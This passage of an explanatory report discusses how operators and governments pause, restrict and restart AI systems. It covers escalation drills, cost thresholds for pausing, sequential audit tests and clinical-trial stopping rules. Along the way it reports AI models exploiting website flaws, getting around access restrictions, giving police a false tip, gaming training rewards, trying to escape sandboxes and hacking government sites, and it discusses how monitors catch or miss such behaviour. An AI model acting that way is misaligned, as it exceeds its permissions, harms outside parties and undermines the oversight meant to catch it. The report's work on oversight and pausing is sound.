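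Its legal basis was uncertain. The department probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Just Security notes that the government does not publish these letters and had never issued such a broad one. According to Rozenshtein, it is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the export rules a strained fit.

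Ten days earlier, a presidential order had ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the government had now imposed mandatory licensing anyway, with less process than its own voluntary scheme. Another developer, OpenAI, limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly approved a wider release.

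Speed is the best argument for the department's action. If the weakness was as serious as Sacks said, attackers could have used it during a month of hearings. But a power this quick and secret is easy to abuse. The left-leaning Center for American Progress warns in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election. There were already grounds for suspicion, because the administration was fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The government finished its framework for reviewing models in August but still had not published it in October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

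Letting officials pause a system first and justify the decision afterward reduces the conflict between speed and fair procedure. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. For example, a law could let officials block a model immediately but require them to give the developer their evidence within a day, and the block would end after ten days unless a judge extended it. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. Under such a law, the June order would have been easier to trust if the danger was real and would have ended sooner if it was not.

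### Timing a pause

Few operators will know how long it takes to escalate a concern and pause a system until they need to do it. They can find out by extending the response-time test for reported concerns into a drill that continues until the system actually stops. As in that test, only the board and a few organisers know that the concern is staged. The drill should use a system that the operator can safely switch off, such as a batch of internal agents doing unimportant work.

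Suppose an engineer reports at 10 pm on a Friday that agents are using passwords they should not have. The organisers record:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 pm | The engineer sends the report |
| 10:40 pm | The manager reads it |
| 1:10 am | The safety officer's deputy answers the telephone |
| 2:00 am | The deputy orders a pause |
| 2:25 am | The control panel shows that all agents have stopped |
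| 9:00 am | Billing records reveal agents still running on a forgotten group of computers, and staff stop them |

The control panel suggested 4 hours 25 minutes, but the real time was 11 hours. The organisers found the difference only because they checked the billing records. They also learned that the safety officer was hard to reach at night.

Some drills should involve a false alarm, to test whether staff also restart the system properly and whether anyone blames the engineer for stopping it. Others should begin with a manager saying no pause is needed, to test whether the engineer takes the concern further. For a frontier developer, most of the delay is likely to come before anyone gives the order, so a drill that times only the shutdown will miss it. Anthropic took down two models used around the world within hours of an order it disagreed with, while OpenAI's hacking tests were running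 again ten days after staff first linked them to suspicious activity.

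## Setting the thresholds for pausing and restarting

An engineer and a manager may agree about the evidence but disagree about whether it is enough to justify a pause. An operator can avoid some of these arguments by writing down in advance which evidence leads to which response, and what has to happen before the system runs normally again.

### Responses short of a full stop

Suppose a city council uses an AI system to decide 10,000 claims for housing benefit a month, and begins to suspect a fault. It has at least five options, from the mildest to the most drastic:

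- Auditors check more decisions, perhaps 20 a day where they used to check 20 a week.
- Caseworkers decide each claim before they see the AI recommendation.
- The council limits the system to simple claims, such as those from people with one employer.
- The council suspends the system, and caseworkers decide everything until stated conditions are met.
- The council withdraws the system for good.

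Checking more decisions takes few resources, but it protects nobody while the auditors work. The second option protects people only if the council has enough caseworkers to read the files properly.

In October 2026 Anthropic chose something like the third. It had found its Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, and getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Claude also gave Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal, but it still cut live internet access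 for all its internal evaluations. It had already done so for some of the riskiest cybersecurity ones.

This is a restriction because the evaluations can continue offline. Anthropic also said it would lift the restriction once it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring can stop this kind of behaviour. That condition would be better if it specified who has to confirm this and with what test. Anthropic can't observe how Claude treats live websites while Claude is disconnected from them, so it will eventually have to build convincing copies or reconnect a few evaluations under close supervision.

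A frontier developer also has to decide which activity to stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describe how OpenAI paused or slowed three activities in 2026. One was *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success.

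| Activity | What OpenAI did | What a pause of this kind leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Slowed the launch of Astra to add safety tests, then gave it to a limited set of organisations first | Staff can still use and train the model |
| Internal use | Stopped frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reach the internet | The public can still use released models |
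| Training | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | Staff and customers can still use existing models |

Delaying a release would not have protected Hugging Face, because the models that attacked it were taking an internal test. Developers need a separate pause for training because models can act during it, often with software tools. They can sometimes undo training as well as pause it. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model began to game its rewards, and resumed from an earlier copy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

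### When a pause is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that the council's system has a serious fault, and *H* the harm a faulty system would do in another month of use. The expected harm from carrying on is *pH*. A month's pause costs *C* whether or not there is a fault. If the pause prevents all the harm, it is the cheaper choice when *C* is less than *pH*, which means when

*p* > *C* / *H*

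Suppose a pause would cost €200,000 in overtime and delays, and a faulty system would do €5 million of harm through unpaid rent, evictions and the work of correcting mistakes. The threshold for pausing is 200,000 / 5,000,000, or 4 per cent. If the council puts the probability of a fault at 5 per cent, it should pause, even though the system is probably fine. Most pauses near this threshold will turn out to be unnecessary, and the council shouldn't punish anyone for them.

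The same calculation applies to restrictions. Suppose that having a caseworker decide every claim the system would refuse costs €50,000 a month and prevents 60 per cent of the harm, or €3 million. This restriction is worth imposing once *p* exceeds 50,000 / 3,000,000, about 1.7 per cent. Moving from the restriction to a full pause costs another €150,000 and prevents the remaining €2 million of harm, so it is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds 7.5 per cent. A good restriction therefore lets the council act earlier and use full pauses less often.

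The rule's weakness is that someone has to estimate *C* and *H*. The council bears *C*, while claimants suffer most of *H*, so the council's managers have a reason to overestimate *C* and underestimate *H*. It would be sensible to have an independent reviewer estimate *H* before anyone is arguing about a particular pause.

Irreversible harm makes early action more valuable. The council can pay a late benefit with interest and end a pause tomorrow, but it can't undo a death. *H* also becomes very large. With the same €200,000 cost and a possible harm of €1 billion, the threshold falls to 0.02 per cent, and nobody can estimate the probability of a fault that precisely. In practice, the system should stay off until there is positive evidence that it is safe. For frontier developers, the clearest example is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can keep a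 copy. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can still withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so publishing weights should require stronger evidence.

People who agree on the costs may still disagree about the probability. The council's engineers might put the chance of a fault at 1 per cent, below the threshold for pausing, while an outside evaluator puts it at 10 per cent, above the threshold. Averaging the two gives 5.5 per cent, which is high enough to trigger a pause. But averaging rewards whoever exaggerates, so the council might prefer to impose the cheaper restriction at once and pay for the test that would best distinguish between the two estimates.

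OpenAI and Anthropic had a public disagreement of this kind in August 2026. OpenAI announced its pauses on 18 August. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The companies were judging different models with different safeguards, so both could have been right. Their practices were also more alike than their public positions. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its own higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping altogether.

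Pausing a system can itself endanger people. Suppose a hospital switches off the software that ranks its emergency patients. Nurses then sort patients by hand, which is slower, and two people a month are seriously harmed by the delay. If a faulty system would seriously harm ten a month, the hospital should pause only when the probability of a fault exceeds 2 / 10, or 20 per cent. If nurses regularly practise sorting by hand, and this cuts the harm from a pause to one patient every two months, the threshold drops to 5 per cent, so the hospital can pause on much weaker evidence of a fault.

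### A running test on audited decisions

The council still needs a way to tell from its audits whether the system has become faulty. It could check several hundred decisions and calculate the error rate, but a faulty system would keep refusing claims until the check was finished. In the 1940s the mathematician Abraham Wald developed a test for inspecting military supplies that can stop after any item. The test works equally well on decisions drawn at random, as in the audits of insurance refusals.

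Before it starts, the council decides to tolerate an error rate of 2 per cent but not one of 5 per cent. It also decides to accept a 5 per cent chance of pausing a system whose error rate is 2 per cent (a false alarm) and a 10 per cent chance of clearing one whose error rate is 5 per cent (a missed fault). Auditors then keep a running score of how many times more likely the results so far would be at an error rate of 5 per cent than at 2 per cent.

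1. The score starts at 1.
2. Each error multiplies it by 0.05 / 0.02, or 2.5.
3. Each correct decision multiplies it by 0.95 / 0.98, or about 0.969.
4. The council pauses the system if the score reaches (1 − 0.10) / 0.05, which is 18.
5. The council clears the system if the score falls to 0.10 / (1 − 0.05), which is about 0.105.

Three errors in a row raise the score only to 15.6, below the limit of 18, so a pause requires at least four. Four errors multiply the score by 39.1, and 24 correct decisions then reduce it to 18.5. A 25th correct decision would bring it just under 18. Four errors within the first 28 cases therefore trigger a pause. If there are no errors, the score drops below 0.105 at the 73rd case, and the system is cleared.

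| Errors so far | Pause if they occur within | Clear when the total reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 73 cases |
| 1 | – | 103 cases |
| 2 | – | 134 cases |
| 3 | – | 164 cases |
| 4 | 28 cases | 195 cases |
| 5 | 59 cases | 225 cases |

On average the test needs fewer than 200 cases if the true rate is 2 or 5 per cent, while a test with a fixed number of cases would need roughly 290. It is slowest when the true rate lies between the two, so the council should set a maximum, perhaps 500 cases, after which a person decides. The speed also depends on how many cases the auditors review. At 20 a week, even a perfect system would not be cleared until the fourth week.

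The test doesn't account for the harm a pause causes. Suppose the council initially saw a 1 per cent chance that the error rate was 5 per cent, and otherwise expected 2 per cent. Two errors in the first 15 cases would raise that chance to just over the cost rule's 4 per cent threshold, long before the score reached 18. The council could respond by restricting the system and auditing much faster, and keep the full pause for four errors in 28. It could also accept more false alarms, as the cost rule suggests it should when pauses do little harm.

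Auditors' mistakes also affect the measured error rate. If auditors catch 80 per cent of wrong decisions and mark 2 per cent of correct ones as wrong, like the reviewers tested earlier with planted cases, a system with a true error rate of 2 per cent will appear to have a rate of about 3.6 per cent. A system with a true rate of 5 per cent will appear to have a rate of 5.9 per cent. The council should use these adjusted rates in the test. The test will then need about 350 cases on average, because the adjusted rates are closer together than the true ones.

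An acceptable overall error rate can hide a serious fault. If foreign students make 5 per cent of the claims, and the system gets 40 per cent of theirs wrong but everyone else's right, the overall error rate is only 2 per cent. The council therefore needs separate tests for groups it has reason to worry about. Some errors should also stop a system the first time they happen, such as a developer's agent breaking into another company's computers.

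Appeals can't replace the random sample. If 2 per cent of 10,000 decisions are wrong, 200 people have good grounds to object. Suppose 60 of them appeal, along with 60 people whose decisions were correct. Half the appeals will succeed, and the score will probably reach 18 within the first ten appeals, even though the system meets the council's standard exactly. If the people harmed are too ill or discouraged to appeal, a bad system passes. A cluster of similar appeals is still a good reason to start a test, and may show auditors which group to sample.

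### How clinical trials decide when to stop

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a new drug appears to be harming patients halfway through a trial. Large trials usually have a *data monitoring board* of doctors and statisticians who are not involved in running the trial. The board sees the interim results for each treatment, which the sponsor, the trial's doctors and the patients normally do not. It then recommends whether to continue, and the sponsor decides.

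Hiding a trial's running results from the people who run it prevents them from adjusting their behaviour to those results. An AI operator has the same reason to hide the running error count from the team responsible for the system. If the team knew that one more error would force a pause, it might argue harder over whether each borderline case counts as an error. But wrongly refused claimants need their money now, and correcting their cases would reveal the errors to the team. The council could have someone outside the team make those corrections.

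Looking at the results repeatedly creates another problem. If researchers test a useless drug five times during a trial, each time accepting a 5 per cent chance of being fooled, the chance of being fooled at least once is about 14 per cent. In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed limits that keep the total at 5 per cent by demanding very strong evidence at first. For five equally spaced looks, the limits are approximately these:

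| Share of the data collected | Stop if a useless drug would produce so large a difference less often than |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.0005 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 0.13 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 4.1 per cent |

The Women's Health Initiative, an American study, used limits of this type when it gave 16,608 women either a combination of oestrogen and progestin or a placebo. On 31 May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, its board recommended stopping. Breast cancer had crossed the limit for harm, and a combined measure of several diseases suggested that the risks outweighed the benefits. The excess was only about eight breast cancers a year for every 10,000 women, but these women were healthy and were taking the hormones partly to prevent disease. The researchers had set the limits so that stopping for harm took less evidence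 than stopping for benefit. They stopped only the trial of the combination, and a parallel trial of oestrogen alone continued until 2004.

Very strict early limits make sense for a trial because it is hard to restart once everyone knows the results. A council can resume using its software within a day, so limits this strict would delay a pause for little reason. They are better suited to deciding whether to withdraw software permanently, or to judging a developer's claim halfway through testing that a model has already proved safe.

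### False alarms and floods of complaints

Each time the council runs its test on a good system, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 5 per cent. If the council runs the test every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is up to 46 per cent. Staff who have seen several unnecessary pauses may dismiss the next warning.

Hospitals call this *alarm fatigue*. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned that an estimated 85 to 99 per cent of alarms from bedside equipment needed no action, and that staff responded by turning alarms down, switching them off or ignoring them. The commission had received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal.

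By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing practice tasks for its models faster than its systems could check them. Automated monitors flagged tasks that a model could cheat on, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags. It could also have a second person check a random sample of the dismissed flags.

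When OpenAI's monitoring reports a probable breach of a critical security boundary, the system now pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An unresolved warning should therefore lead to a pause, whereas in June staff had advised that stopping "was not required". Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's August announcement left the decision to the teams, who could still hesitate. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers, and OpenAI has to weigh this against the risk of missing a breach.

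Sorting alarms in stages reduces the work. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for past break-ins by scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagging 9.2 million. At a minute each, people would have needed more than 150,000 hours to read the flagged transcripts. Claude reviewed them instead and found the four serious incidents Anthropic already knew about, and no others as severe. Finding all four is encouraging, but people should still read a sample of the transcripts it rejected, because Claude was checking other Claude models.

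Complaints can overwhelm a reviewer in the same way, especially now that software can write thousands of plausible ones in an afternoon. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plans for internet regulation. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had used software to submit 7.7 million of them. At the end of January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used data-transfer program curl, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws because poor AI-written reports had taken up too much of his team's time. By then, fewer than 5 per cent of all the reports they received were genuine.

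An operator should never pause a system because of the number of complaints alone, since someone could send thousands to shut down a service they disliked or to bury a real complaint. Suppose a council receives 5,000 complaints in a weekend. It can first check which ones include the reference number of an actual decision. If 400 do, staff can group them by the fault they allege, which might leave only 12 different allegations to investigate. The council should give whoever sent the other 4,600 a chance to supply a number. It should not reject complaints for being written by AI, since people who struggle with official forms may have good reason to use it.

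Deadlines need similar protection. The example escalation ladder in the previous section restricts a system when nobody answers an urgent concern in time, so an attacker could force a restriction by sending hundreds of urgent concerns. Only identified employees, evaluators and people with a real case should be able to trigger the deadline. Mass complaints don't affect the random audit, because auditors choose the files.

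### Conditions for restarting

Operators face pressure to restart a system as soon as they pause it. In 2017 the department behind Robodebt resumed income averaging after a six-month pause without resolving the practice's legal problem. Before restarting, an operator should find the cause of the failure, have someone independent test the repair, and correct past cases. It should then bring the system back in stages.

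An operator can test a suspected cause by trying to reproduce the fault. Anthropic suspected that training tasks which rewarded cheating had contributed to its models' break-ins, so it trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model tried to escape its sandbox and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than several of the company's public models. The result supports the explanation but does not prove that these tasks contributed to the original break-ins, and Anthropic does not think rewarding cheating was the only cause. Meanwhile, it had resumed most training and its internal cybersecurity evaluations with stronger sandboxes and monitoring. Restarting before the cause is certain can be reasonable if the new restrictions would contain the fault whatever its cause, but the operator should admit that it is relying on those restrictions.

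People who repair a system tend to test for the problems they already had in mind. When outside organisations test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards, Anthropic now asks them to first have each model try to escape its sandbox, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This test is demanding, but an independent reviewer should choose the attacks and see the failures. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, after the company had restarted most of its work.

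A repaired system also needs more evidence than one that has never failed. Suppose the council thinks there is an even chance that its repair did not work and the error rate is still 5 per cent. After 73 correct decisions in a row, that chance is still about 9 per cent, more than twice the threshold for pausing. It falls below 4 per cent after 103 correct decisions in a row. The council can gather this evidence safely by letting the software process claims while caseworkers make the actual decisions.

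To correct past cases, the operator has to search for everyone the fault could have affected. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. It missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which staff discovered only while assembling material for METR. The council should search its records for every claim with the same features and pay people what it owes them without requiring an appeal.

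The council might bring the system back in stages, giving it a tenth of the claims for a month, then half, then all of them, with the same pausing rule at each stage. OpenAI worked through its research jobs one at a time and moved safety work to the new, more secure environments first. It restarted its largest training run in late August under new safety and security requirements, while still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

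About a month later, OpenAI paused the training of one of its frontier models again. Europa Press linked this pause to several incidents, including the company's agents hacking US government websites. The August conditions may have been too weak, or the new monitoring may have caught behaviour that used to go unnoticed. OpenAI could show which explanation is right by publishing the date of each incident and whether its old monitoring would have detected it.
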